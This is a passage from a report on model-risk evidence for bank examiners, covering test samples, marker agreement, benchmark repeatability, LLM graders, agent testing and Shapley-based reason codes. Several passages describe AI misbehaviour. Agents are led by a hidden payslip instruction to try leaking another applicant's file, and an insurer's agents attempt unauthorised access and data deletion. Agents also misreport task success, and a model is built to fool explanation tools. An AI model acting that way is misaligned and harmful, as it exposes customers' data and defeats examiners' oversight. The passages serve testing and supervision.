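Even then, part of the answer requires judgement to assess. Testers can check the income figure against the documents, but two good underwriters may disagree about whether a summary should mention a small overdraft. The FSB notes that this need for judgement makes tests of generative AI harder to automate, and that a small change in a prompt's wording can change the output a great deal. Agents are even harder to test because testers have to judge the steps as well as the result.

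| | Credit model | Summaries | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers compare the output with | Repayment or default | The source documents, read by an expert | The finished task, and the rules on each step |
| Same input twice | Same score | Possibly different text | Possibly different steps |
| What they count | Loans | Summaries with errors, by seriousness | Tasks and steps |
| What makes the test out of date | A change in the model, borrowers or economy | A change in the model, prompt or documents | Also a change in tools or permissions |

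### Building a test set from the bank's own cases

The FSB gives the example of a financial institution that uses a language model to evaluate prospectuses and draft outlines of financial statements. Some employees check whether the output is faithful to the source documents and whether it contains anything made up. Specialists judge how well the model handles technical topics, and testers run the same query several times, hours or days apart. The institution kept the system after these tests, but a person must check all output before it circulates internally. Staff must also keep their prompts within set limits, and specialists still test samples.

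This is a sensible outline, but the FSB does not say how many documents the testers read, how many errors they found or how many they would have accepted. An examiner would also need these numbers.

Larkmoor receives about 50,000 applications a quarter. For a test in May 2026, software draws 300 at random from the log for January to March. The validators keep the full list and the random seed so that an examiner can reproduce the draw. They grade the summaries that underwriters read, because a fresh run might produce better ones. They don't show the sample to the people who write the prompt, who could otherwise adjust it until it handled those 300 cases well. Applications with blurred photographs stay in the sample, since underwriters received summaries of those too.

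If a tenth of applicants send photographs, a random sample of 300 applications will include only about 30 with photographs. The bank can test more of them, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it tests 150 applications with photographs and finds errors in 9 (6%), then tests 150 without and finds errors in 3 (2%). The raw average is 4%, but the error rate for the bank's real mix of applications is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.4%.

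Before anyone marks a summary, the validators write down what counts as an error. Larkmoor treats an error as material if it could change the lending decision:

| What the marker finds | Class |
|---|---|
| Monthly income wrong by more than 3% | Material |
| A debt repayment of $50 a month or more left out | Material |
| An income, debt or employer that appears in none of the documents | Material |
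| A recommendation to approve or refuse | Material, because it is outside the system's approved use |
| A misspelt employer or a smaller error in a figure | Harmless |
| Clumsy wording | Not an error |

The report has to count material and harmless errors separately, because a 4% error rate could mean 12 misspelt employer names or 12 invented salaries. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* summarises an April 2026 workshop that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, organised with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. At the workshop, a panel of current and former heads of model risk management from large financial firms stressed that the amount of testing needed depends on the worst case, and that even a 5% error rate can be huge in some settings.

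### Two markers and a measure of agreement

Two underwriters who didn't handle the applications mark all 300 summaries, and neither sees the other's marks:

| | Second marker: error | Second marker: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First marker: error | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| First marker: no error | 4 | 282 | 286 |
| Total | 13 | 287 | 300 |

They agree on 291 of the 300, or 97%. That sounds excellent, but most of the summaries are fine, and two markers who passed everything unread would agree 100% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

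kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is (14/300 × 13/300) + (286/300 × 287/300), or 0.914, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or 0.65. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because kappa depends on how rare errors are, the report should also include the table, so an examiner can see that the two markers agreed on only half of the 18 summaries that either flagged.

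A third expert settles the nine disputes. Suppose this leaves 12 summaries with errors, all harmless. The bank should keep the original marks alongside the settled ones, since repeated disputes over one rule suggest it is unclear.

Human markers often disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 markers of programming work showed almost no agreement, even though they shared written rules. They were also inconsistent when they re-marked their own work. In clinical examinations for British doctors, differences in markers' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Participants at the Turing workshop questioned whether human marking should be the gold standard, because people mark consistently only if they have detailed instructions, explicit rules and lists of edge cases.

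A bank can test its markers' consistency by giving them the same summary more than once. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs, judges saw each of 12 pairs of proofs three times. One of the four human raters spent a median of about seven seconds on material designed to take 90 to 120 seconds to read. The researchers chose repeat consistency as their test for excluding raters only after computing results with all four. Choosing the test that late makes it possible to exclude someone because their answers are inconvenient. Larkmoor should set its exclusion rule before marking starts and record how long each marker spends on each summary.

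### What 300 summaries without a material error can prove

The earlier calculation for 60 clean review files also applies here. If the markers find no material errors in 300 random summaries, Larkmoor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives about the same limit. A 1% rate would still mean 2,000 material errors in 200,000 applications a year. If the markers find one material error, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or more than 3,000 errors a year.

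The calculation assumes that the markers notice every material error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.25%, or 2,500 errors a year. The validators can measure the share that markers notice by planting summaries with known errors among the real ones, then leaving the planted summaries out of the results.

To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 200 errors a year, the bank would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no material errors. If two markers each spent ten minutes on every summary, this would take 1,000 hours.

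Monthly tests help, but their combined results can make the current model seem better tested than it is. Suppose the vendor updates the model every month, and Larkmoor marks 300 summaries from each version without finding a material error. After a year it has marked 3,600, enough to put the year's average rate of material errors below about 0.08%. But only 300 came from the newest version, so the upper limit on the error rate of the system now in use is still about 1%.

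According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring under the OCC's November framework may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. Random samples are a poor way to find rare events, so Larkmoor would do better to collect unusual cases on purpose, such as applicants with two employers or payslips in a foreign currency, and report those results separately. The 1% limit doesn't apply to hand-picked cases.

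### Running the same case again

Testers who run each case once can't see how much the output varies from run to run. If a system gets a task right 95% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of five correct runs in a row is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

However, the runs may not be independent. Two systems could each score about 95% on a single run of 100 tasks, one because it always fails the same 5 tasks and passes the rest, and the other because it has a 5% chance of failing any task on any run. The first would pass 95 tasks on all five runs, but the second would pass only about 77 on all five. The bank can deal with the first system by sending the difficult kinds of document to a person, but it can't predict where the second will fail. Validators have to repeat the runs to tell the two apart.

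Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark around this problem. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are meant to be easy for people, and individual volunteers got 91% of the original question in each group right. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question, without tools. If c of the six runs are correct, the single-try score is c/6, and the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is

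C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. With five correct runs out of six, the single-try score is 83% but the four-run score is 5/15, or 33%. For the strictest measure, the researchers multiply the four-run scores of all four questions in a group, so a model has to be right 16 times out of 16.

| Model | Single try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole group, 16 of 16 | 16 of 16, vision groups only |
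|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 51.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Small differences between models also grew. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every try had to be right.

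GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 97.8% accuracy per run and answered 92.4% of questions correctly in all 16 runs. The second figure would have been about 70% if its failures had been independent and evenly spread across questions, but most of them were on a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Across all 18 models, persistent failures and run-to-run variation each explained about half of the shortfall.

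The single-run rate is the right one for estimating how many of Larkmoor's summaries are wrong each year, because the bank produces one summary per application. Consistency matters more for an agent that repeats a task all day.

Testing one example of each kind of document isn't enough either. The questions came in groups of four that were nearly the same, and among the 12 strongest models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one question. Larkmoor can use the same method by changing an applicant's name, the order of the payslips or their layout, then checking that the income figure in the summary stays the same.

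Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and counting those runs as correct would have raised its strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A bank should list refusals and cut-off outputs separately from wrong answers, because an underwriter will notice a missing summary but may not notice a wrong one.

### Why a public score is weak evidence about a bank's own use

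Larkmoor's vendor will probably offer a benchmark score, such as 95% on questions about company filings. Filings are typed documents in fairly standard formats, whereas Larkmoor's applicants send crooked photographs of payslips from thousands of employers. The bank also uses its own prompt and marking rules. A model could do well on the filings and still misread many payslips.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which isn't about finance, gives some reason to worry about models' accuracy on photographs. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning time from its low to its high setting increased its strictest score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Many wrong answers were only off by one or wrong in a single element, but even one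 wrong digit in a salary figure can be a material error.

An examiner can't turn these scores into an error rate for Larkmoor, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in earlier trials. This makes the benchmark harder for models than a typical day's work. A different set of questions would have given different percentages, and possibly a different ranking.

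Another weakness of public questions is that a model may have seen them in training. For this reason, the Google team published only about a fifth of its questions. A bank's own applications are much less likely to be in a vendor's training data, if the contract bars the vendor from training on them.

The model risk managers at the Turing workshop considered benchmarks useful for checking basic functions, such as handling numbers and reading tables, but thought they revealed little about why a system fails, how reliable it is or how bad its worst outcome could be. In a poll, participants most wanted benchmarks for following policy, staying within boundaries and handing over to a person, and for rare failures with serious consequences.

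The FCA also considers more than the model in its programme for testing AI in live use. The trade publication QA Financial quotes Ed Towers, the FCA's head of advanced analytics and data science, as saying that the "AI system" includes the deployment context, human involvement, evaluation methods, and controls on inputs and outputs. A benchmark score covers only part of that system. It can help Larkmoor choose which models to try, but the bank still needs the 300 marked summaries.

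### Language models as markers

Expert marking is slow, and five runs of 300 cases would give experts 1,500 summaries to read. Banks therefore use software for part of the marking.

*ClearBank*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how one bank tests its generative AI for precision, correct answers, hallucinations and toxicity, alongside human evaluation. For summaries, the bank also uses ROUGE, an older measure based on how many words a summary shares with a reference text. If the reference reads "The applicant earns $4,150 a month before tax", a summary that is identical except for a wrong figure of $4,510 matches seven of the eight words (88%). "Gross monthly pay is $4,150" is correct but matches only one (13%). ROUGE may help a bank notice that its summaries have changed, but it is poor evidence that they are accurate.

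A language model can compare meanings instead. The bank gives it the payslips, the summary and the marking rules, and it returns a verdict. The panel at the Turing workshop thought this might work for summaries but was much less suitable for agents, where the marker has to assess decisions and logic. Some participants suggested that an AI marker with explicit rules could be easier to audit than a person. This is plausible because a bank can run the same marker on thousands of old cases and store every verdict.

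Language models have known biases when they mark other models' work. They tend to prefer longer answers, to favour one of two answers because of its position, and to be lenient with text from the same model. The validators can pad a summary with harmless sentences to see whether its mark improves, swap the order of the answers, and use a marker from another provider. Errors that the summarising model and the marker share are harder to catch. If both read a blurred 3 as an 8, the marker will pass the wrong income.

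Larkmoor can correct for a marker's mistakes if it knows how often the marker makes them. Say the marker catches 80% of the summaries with errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If r is the true error rate, then

flag rate = 0.80 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

r = (flag rate − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

The marker flags 8% of the summaries, so r is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Over a year it would flag 16,000 of the 200,000 summaries, of which 6,400 would contain errors and 9,600 would be good. It would fail to flag another 1,600 summaries with errors. A bank that used the flag rate as its error rate would report twice the true rate, and one that checked only flagged summaries would miss a fifth of the errors.

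The corrected figure is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If Larkmoor measured the 5% false-flag rate on 200 good summaries, with 10 false flags, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%, and the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. With 100 false flags in 2,000 good summaries, the range for the true error rate narrows to between about 3% and 5%. The 80% catch rate is harder to measure, because a random sample of 300 summaries with a 4% error rate contains only 12 errors. Planting errors would give the bank more to test with, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

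Kelly and colleagues used a language model to grade their exam. A model from another company then reviewed the failed answers and judged that 3% of them might be correct or defensible. This is useful evidence of how often the grader marked good answers wrong, but the review couldn't reveal wrong answers that the grader had passed. Two models also sorted the failures by cause and agreed on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. They agreed more than Larkmoor's two underwriters did, but the researchers only spot-checked the labels by hand, and both models could have made the same mistakes.

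To justify relying on an automated marker, Larkmoor would need to keep:

- the marker's exact model version, prompt, marking rules and settings;
- the expert-marked cases it was tested on, with proof that the experts marked them before seeing its verdicts;
- counts of errors caught, errors missed and false flags, separately for material errors and for each main type of document;
- the results of the tests for bias;
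- regular expert checks of both flagged and unflagged summaries, and a fresh test whenever the marker or the summarising model changes.

The unflagged summaries are easy to forget, but unless the bank checks some of them, it can't tell if its marker has stopped detecting a certain kind of error.

### Testing what an agent does

In the FSB's example, a financial institution starts by giving agents a few simple operational tasks. Staff test every task an agent is allowed to do, repeat the tests at different times and try to force it into forbidden actions, such as reaching financial accounts. The institution keeps its agents away from customers, financial accounts and anything that requires legal or regulatory compliance. Staff can also have an agent follow a checklist, and investigate if it skips a step or can't complete one. Larkmoor's agent already goes beyond those limits because it emails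 customers to ask for payslips missing from their applications, so the bank should have more evidence than the institution in the example.

Suppose the validators give the agent 200 test tasks:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Obtained the right document, every step permitted | 176 |
| Obtained the right document, at least one step not permitted | 6 |
| Could not obtain it and correctly handed the task to staff | 12 |
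| Failed in some other way | 6 |

The bank could report a success rate of 91%, counting every task in which the agent got the document. It could report 88% by not counting the six tasks with a forbidden step as successes, or 94% by then adding the 12 correct handovers. The bank could honestly report any of these rates if it defined the rate in the report. The 91% is the least useful to an examiner because it counts a task as a success even when the agent looked through another applicant's file.

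The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's point that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If each of 200 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 82%. An agent may correct some of its mistakes, so the final result can be right more often than that.

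Good business results don't prove that an agent is accurate either. The Asian Banker describes a bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud. The agent has helped write or update three out of four of these rules. It also helped reduce the bank's fraud losses, which were more than 20% lower in the first half of financial year 2026 than a year earlier. But the bank's fraud team approves every rule before it goes live, so the fall in losses is due to both the agent and the team, and perhaps to changes in crime. To judge the agent alone, an examiner would want to know how many of its proposals the team accepted, changed or rejected.

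### Forbidden attempts and access to tools

An agent's record should include the actions it attempted but failed to complete. In October 2026 the FSB published its final report on AI practices. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) highlights a case study in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

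Larkmoor could run a similar test by hiding text in a payslip that tells the agent to email another applicant's file to the sender. Suppose the agent tries to obey in 4 of 50 such tests, and the permission check blocks all four. A report of "no unauthorised disclosures in 50 tests" would be accurate, but it would omit that the agent tried to follow the attacker's instruction 8% of the time and that only the permission check prevented the disclosures. If the log records only completed actions, nobody can discover the blocked attempts afterwards.

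The bank also cannot apply the zero-error limit to these tests, because that calculation needs a random sample and nobody can draw one from all the tricks that attackers might try. A new trick might work every time. The useful records are the list of attacks, who designed them, what the agent attempted and which control stopped it. Even so, participants in the Turing workshop's poll considered stress tests and adversarial tests more informative about how agents behave in use than benchmarks or trials in a closed environment.

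The FSB suggests monitoring which tools and data an agent uses, since unusual access can be a sign that it is going beyond its task. Larkmoor can compare what the agent is allowed to open, what its tasks require and what it opened. If 1,000 tasks each require one loan file and the log lists 1,240 opened files, staff need to explain the extra 240. Some may belong to joint applicants. If any don't, Larkmoor has a reason to narrow the agent's permissions, even if every task was completed successfully.

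The records the FSB lists include the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, and the final outcome, with the agent's own interpretation of success. The agent's claim of success is easier to check than whether its written reasoning is a true account of how it decided. If the agent closes a task as "February payslip received" and the file contains January's, validators can see the error by opening the document. They should check a random sample of closed tasks this way, because an agent that misjudges its own success will not report the failure.

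The workshop's panel said that testing every possible use by brute force isn't practical for agents. Participants said the most underestimated risk was failures that appear only in live, interconnected systems. A bank can reduce the testing it needs to do by giving the agent fewer permissions. If Larkmoor can't adequately test what its agent does with credit reports, it can remove the agent's access to them. An examiner can check this by asking staff to have the agent request a report and seeing whether the system blocks the request, which is far easier than checking a claim that the agent uses credit reports properly.

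## Evidence that a model's decisions can be explained

Accuracy tests can show an examiner how often Larkmoor's credit model is right, but not why it gave application A-48213 a 12.1% risk of default. If the bank calls the model explainable, the bank may mean that validators know which inputs matter most across all applicants, that staff can work out what drove one applicant's score, or only that refused applicants receive a reason by post.

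Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Missed payments may be the most important input overall, but the model may have given an applicant with no missed payments a poor score because of debt. A letter that gives "excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason may be all the applicant needs, but a validator would learn almost nothing from it about the model's several hundred decision trees.

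| What the bank explains | Who mostly needs it | Larkmoor's record |
|---|---|---|
| The model as a whole | Validators and examiners | Ranking of inputs across a quarter's applications |
| One decision | Underwriters, and examiners checking a file | Contribution of each input to the score of A-48213 |
| The reason for a refusal | The applicant | The notice of 13 March 2025 |

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor assessing whether a model is explainable may have to conclude "yes, to a certain extent". An examiner therefore needs to know which aspects of a model a bank says it can explain, and how well.

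Analysts often explain a whole model by combining explanations of single decisions. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, averaged such explanations over thousands of cases for a model of mortgage risk. They also compared the complex model with a simpler one and found that, apart from a few inputs such as the interest rate, the two had very similar main drivers. But if an input adds 0.5 to the scores of half the applicants and subtracts 0.5 from the rest, its average contribution is zero, even though it affects every score. Averaging the sizes of the contributions and ignoring their signs avoids this, but doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers scores.

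### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. A credit scorecard gives points for each answer on the application and adds them up. Staff can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom, or print and inspect a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Larkmoor's model has several hundred trees, which is too many for a person to hold in mind and see what they add up to, even though each tree is readable on its own.

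For a model like that, the bank needs an explanation method, a procedure that estimates which inputs drove an output. One common method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of an applicant's details, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input among the applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would have altered the decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

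An examiner can check a scorecard's decision by hand because the calculation is itself the explanation. If a model needs a separate explanation method, the examiner must rely on a second piece of software, which can be wrong even when the model is right. This is a real drawback, and the gain in accuracy from using such a model may be as small as it was among Nykredit's Danish borrowers.

### Shapley values by hand

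SHAP, one of the explanation methods British financial firms use most, uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its players.

Suppose a small model has only two inputs, debt and payment record. It predicts a 20% default risk for an applicant with high debt and a missed payment. To explain this, the bank needs someone to compare the applicant with. Reference applicant A has modest debt and a clean record, and a predicted risk of 4%. The software then runs the model on two people who don't exist, each with one of the applicant's details and one of the reference applicant's:

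| Debt | Payment record | Risk with reference A | Risk with reference B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's | Reference's | 4% | 3% |
| Applicant's | Reference's | 9% | 10% |
| Reference's | Applicant's | 10% | 8% |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 20% | 20% |

With reference A, switching to the applicant's debt first raises the risk from 4% to 9%, or 5 points. Switching to it second, after the missed payment, raises the risk from 10% to 20%, or 10 points. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

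Debt = (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 points

Missed payment = (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5 points

Together they make up the whole 16-point gap between 4% and 20%, and the missed payment is the main reason.

Reference applicant B owes less than A but has an old late payment on file. The applicant's debt stands out more against B, and the missed payment stands out less:

Debt = (7 + 12) / 2 = 9.5 points

Missed payment = (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 points

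Debt is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct, but one compares the applicant with A and the other with B. A list of reasons therefore means little unless the bank records the reference with it. In practice the reference is usually a group, and the software averages over its members. The bank should fix that group before it scores anyone, because staff could otherwise pick a group that produces the reason they want.

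For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = sum over sets S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software either uses a faster method that works for decision trees or samples combinations at random. If it samples, the bank also has to keep the random seed.

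The scale of the contributions also needs to be recorded. Software for tree models often divides F, the model's total, among the inputs rather than dividing the probability. In F, the contributions with reference A are 0.84 for debt and 0.95 for the missed payment, which is the same order as for the probability. The order is always the same with two inputs, but it can change with three or more.

### From a contribution to a reason code

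In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must state the specific reasons, which the industry calls reason codes, or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

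On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how this applies to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that simply ticked reasons on the bureau's sample forms. But the circulars only interpreted the regulation, and the wording they relied on is still in the commentary. A bank that can't say why its model refused someone is in much the same legal position as before, with less guidance on what will satisfy the bureau.

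Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the notice to refused applicants. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged all three changes in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October.

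The commentary accepts two methods for choosing reasons but doesn't prescribe one. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gave an applicant 20 points for debt and 30 for payment record. If people who only just passed averaged 32 and 38, the shortfalls are 12 and 8, and debt is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 34 and 46, the shortfalls are 14 and 16, and payment record is the main reason. So even when anyone can read the model, the lender still has to choose a reference group, and that choice can change the main reason.

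Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of one of these. The commentary doesn't mention Shapley values, and a gradient-boosted model doesn't assign points to each factor, so Larkmoor would have to argue that its results are similar enough. To support that argument, the validators could apply the Shapley software and an accepted method to the same scorecard, count how often the reasons match, and keep the comparison on file.

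For A-48213, suppose Larkmoor's reference group is approved applicants whose predicted risk was between 8% and 10%. Their average F is −2.32, and the applicant's is −1.98, so the method has 0.34 to divide:

| Input | Contribution to F | Wording in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment in the past year | +0.31 | Delinquent credit obligations |
| Debt repayments relative to income | +0.22 | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
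| Card balances close to their limits | +0.12 | Left out |
| Time in current job | −0.18 | None |
| All other inputs | −0.13 | None |

An examiner should be suspicious of the last line, because it could combine one input at +0.40 with several others that add up to −0.53. The notice would then have left out the largest reason, and under the commentary a lender may not exclude any factor that was a principal reason. Grouping also affects how the reasons rank. If Larkmoor counted card balances and debt repayments as one factor, debt would contribute 0.34, more than the missed payment. The order of the reasons has no legal force, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so in a longer table the grouping can determine which ones the applicant sees.

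The wording of a reason can also make it false, even when the calculation behind it is correct. Appendix C to Regulation B, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, warns that a lender can't simply tick the closest reason on the sample form. A lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". It also can't give the key factors that came with a credit bureau's score as its own reasons, because those explain the bureau's score and not the lender's decision. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

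The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the model's score decided the refusal, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the applicant passed on the score but an underwriter refused the loan, the reasons must be factors the underwriter reviewed. In a borderline case that the underwriter decided, they must come from both. Larkmoor can give the correct reasons only if its log records whether the underwriter followed the score or had other grounds.

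Suppose an applicant scores 7%, but the language model's summary includes a $600 monthly debt that appears in none of the documents, and the underwriter refuses the loan because of it. The stated reason, "excessive obligations", accurately describes what the underwriter considered, even though the debt doesn't exist. Refused applicants in Colorado should soon find such errors more easily. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct it.

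To test the reasons in a notice, an examiner needs:

- the logged inputs and the model version;
- the explanation software's version, settings, scale and random seed;
- the definition of the reference group, the date the bank fixed it, and a frozen copy of the group's data;
- the contribution of every input, including those that the notice left out;
- the table that turns inputs into wording, with its version and approver;
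- the rule for grouping inputs and for choosing how many reasons to give;
- the notice as sent.

The CFPB's text of Regulation B requires a bank to keep the information it used to evaluate an application, the notice of its decision and the statement of reasons. It doesn't expressly mention records of how much each input contributed to the model's decision. Software often calculates these contributions after the decision, so a bank could argue that it never used them to evaluate the applicant. An examiner may therefore find the stated reasons on file but not the calculations behind them.

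### Experiments on explanation methods

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered this problem in their work. The researchers also compared six methods on several datasets, including one on loan applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and how they ranked. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners chose between them by habit or personal preference. Larkmoor should therefore record which method it will use, and why, before it sees the results.

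A dishonest firm can also build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using data that included 1,000 German loan applicants. Their model decided by sex alone when the data looked like a real applicant's. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered versions of applicants' data, which often contain odd combinations of details. The model detected these artificial cases and scored them on something harmless, such as loan instalments as a share of income. The explanations then tended to show the harmless input as the main factor in its decisions, although LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

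An examiner who suspects this can use real applicants from the log instead of artificial cases. Among 200,000 applicants, some pairs will be nearly identical except for the suspect input. If their scores differ sharply but the explanations rank that input near the bottom, something is wrong. The examiner should also check that the bank explained the same model file it uses for lending, because an accurate explanation of a different model would be just as misleading.

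FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with researchers from Stanford University to test tools that explain models' predictions. They tested products that lenders can buy from seven companies, along with free software, on models that predict credit card default. One test checked whether changing the inputs that a tool named would change the model's prediction. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) reported that some tools identified important inputs reliably, even in complex models, but that no tool did best on every test. This means a bank can find a tool that works for its model, but naming a well-known tool in a validation report is not evidence that the tool works for that bank.

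More recent work is less encouraging. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two Bank of England staff members writing in a personal capacity, created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median correlation of about 0.20. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so the researchers knew exactly how important each input was. They fitted four kinds of model, applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots (which chart the average prediction as one input varies), and repeated everything 500 times.

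When the inputs were independent, all four methods ranked them almost perfectly by true importance. When the inputs were correlated, the median agreement with the true ranking for the ten most important inputs typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, and in some runs it was negative. Inputs from the true top three often dropped out of the top ten, and inputs with little or no importance rose into it.

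Correlated inputs cause problems because the methods change one input while leaving others unchanged. A large loan normally comes with a large monthly repayment. If the software combines the applicant's $40,000 loan with the reference applicant's $90 repayment, it runs the model on a loan that no bank would make and that was absent from the model's training data.

A weakness of the experiment is that Cickovic and Serafino compared each explanation with the process that generated the data, not with what the model had learned. A model can learn to rely on an unimportant input because it is correlated with an important one. An explanation that ranks this input highly would then describe the model correctly but be counted as wrong. An example in the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), slides that present the same research, is consistent with this. An input whose true rank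 was 35th out of 50 came in the top three in 8 of 16 rankings, which were those that all four methods produced for the two tree-based models. Since all four methods gave this result for the same models, those models probably do rely on that input.

This distinction matters a good deal for a reason code. The commentary requires the factors "actually considered or scored", so a lender has to report what the model used, even if that input has no real connection with default. The result is more worrying for a validator who wants to know whether the model makes sense. Either the explanation is wrong or the model relies on the wrong inputs, and the validator can't tell which from the ranking alone.

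Cickovic and Serafino consider methods that allow for correlation between inputs impractical for routine use. One method needs an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, and another needs a map of what causes what. Both require a lot of computation.

### Tests a bank can put on file

Larkmoor can test its own explanations in three ways. Suppose the validators draw 500 refusals at random from the log.

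An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model does. A common check is that the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, but exact Shapley values always do, so passing shows only that the software ran properly. A better test uses a model whose reasons the validators already know. They write a small scorecard by hand, score the 500 real applicants with it, run the explanation software and count how often it identifies the main reason correctly. If it does so for 460 applicants, the rate is 92%. The scorecard wasn't trained, so it can't have learned to use the wrong inputs, and any error comes from the explanation method. The scorecard should also include a rule that combines two inputs, such as extra points lost for having both high debt and a missed payment, because the real model has many such combinations.

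Stability is whether the reasons survive changes that shouldn't matter. The results might look like this:

| Change | Notices with a different set of reasons, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| New random seed | 6 |
| New sample from the same reference group | 31 |
| Income changed by 1% | 14 |

The validators should count changes in the set of reasons sent, not in their order. Swapping two reasons with contributions of 0.31 and 0.30 makes no difference to an applicant who sees both. The 31 changed notices suggest that the reference sample is too small. A stable explanation can still be wrong.

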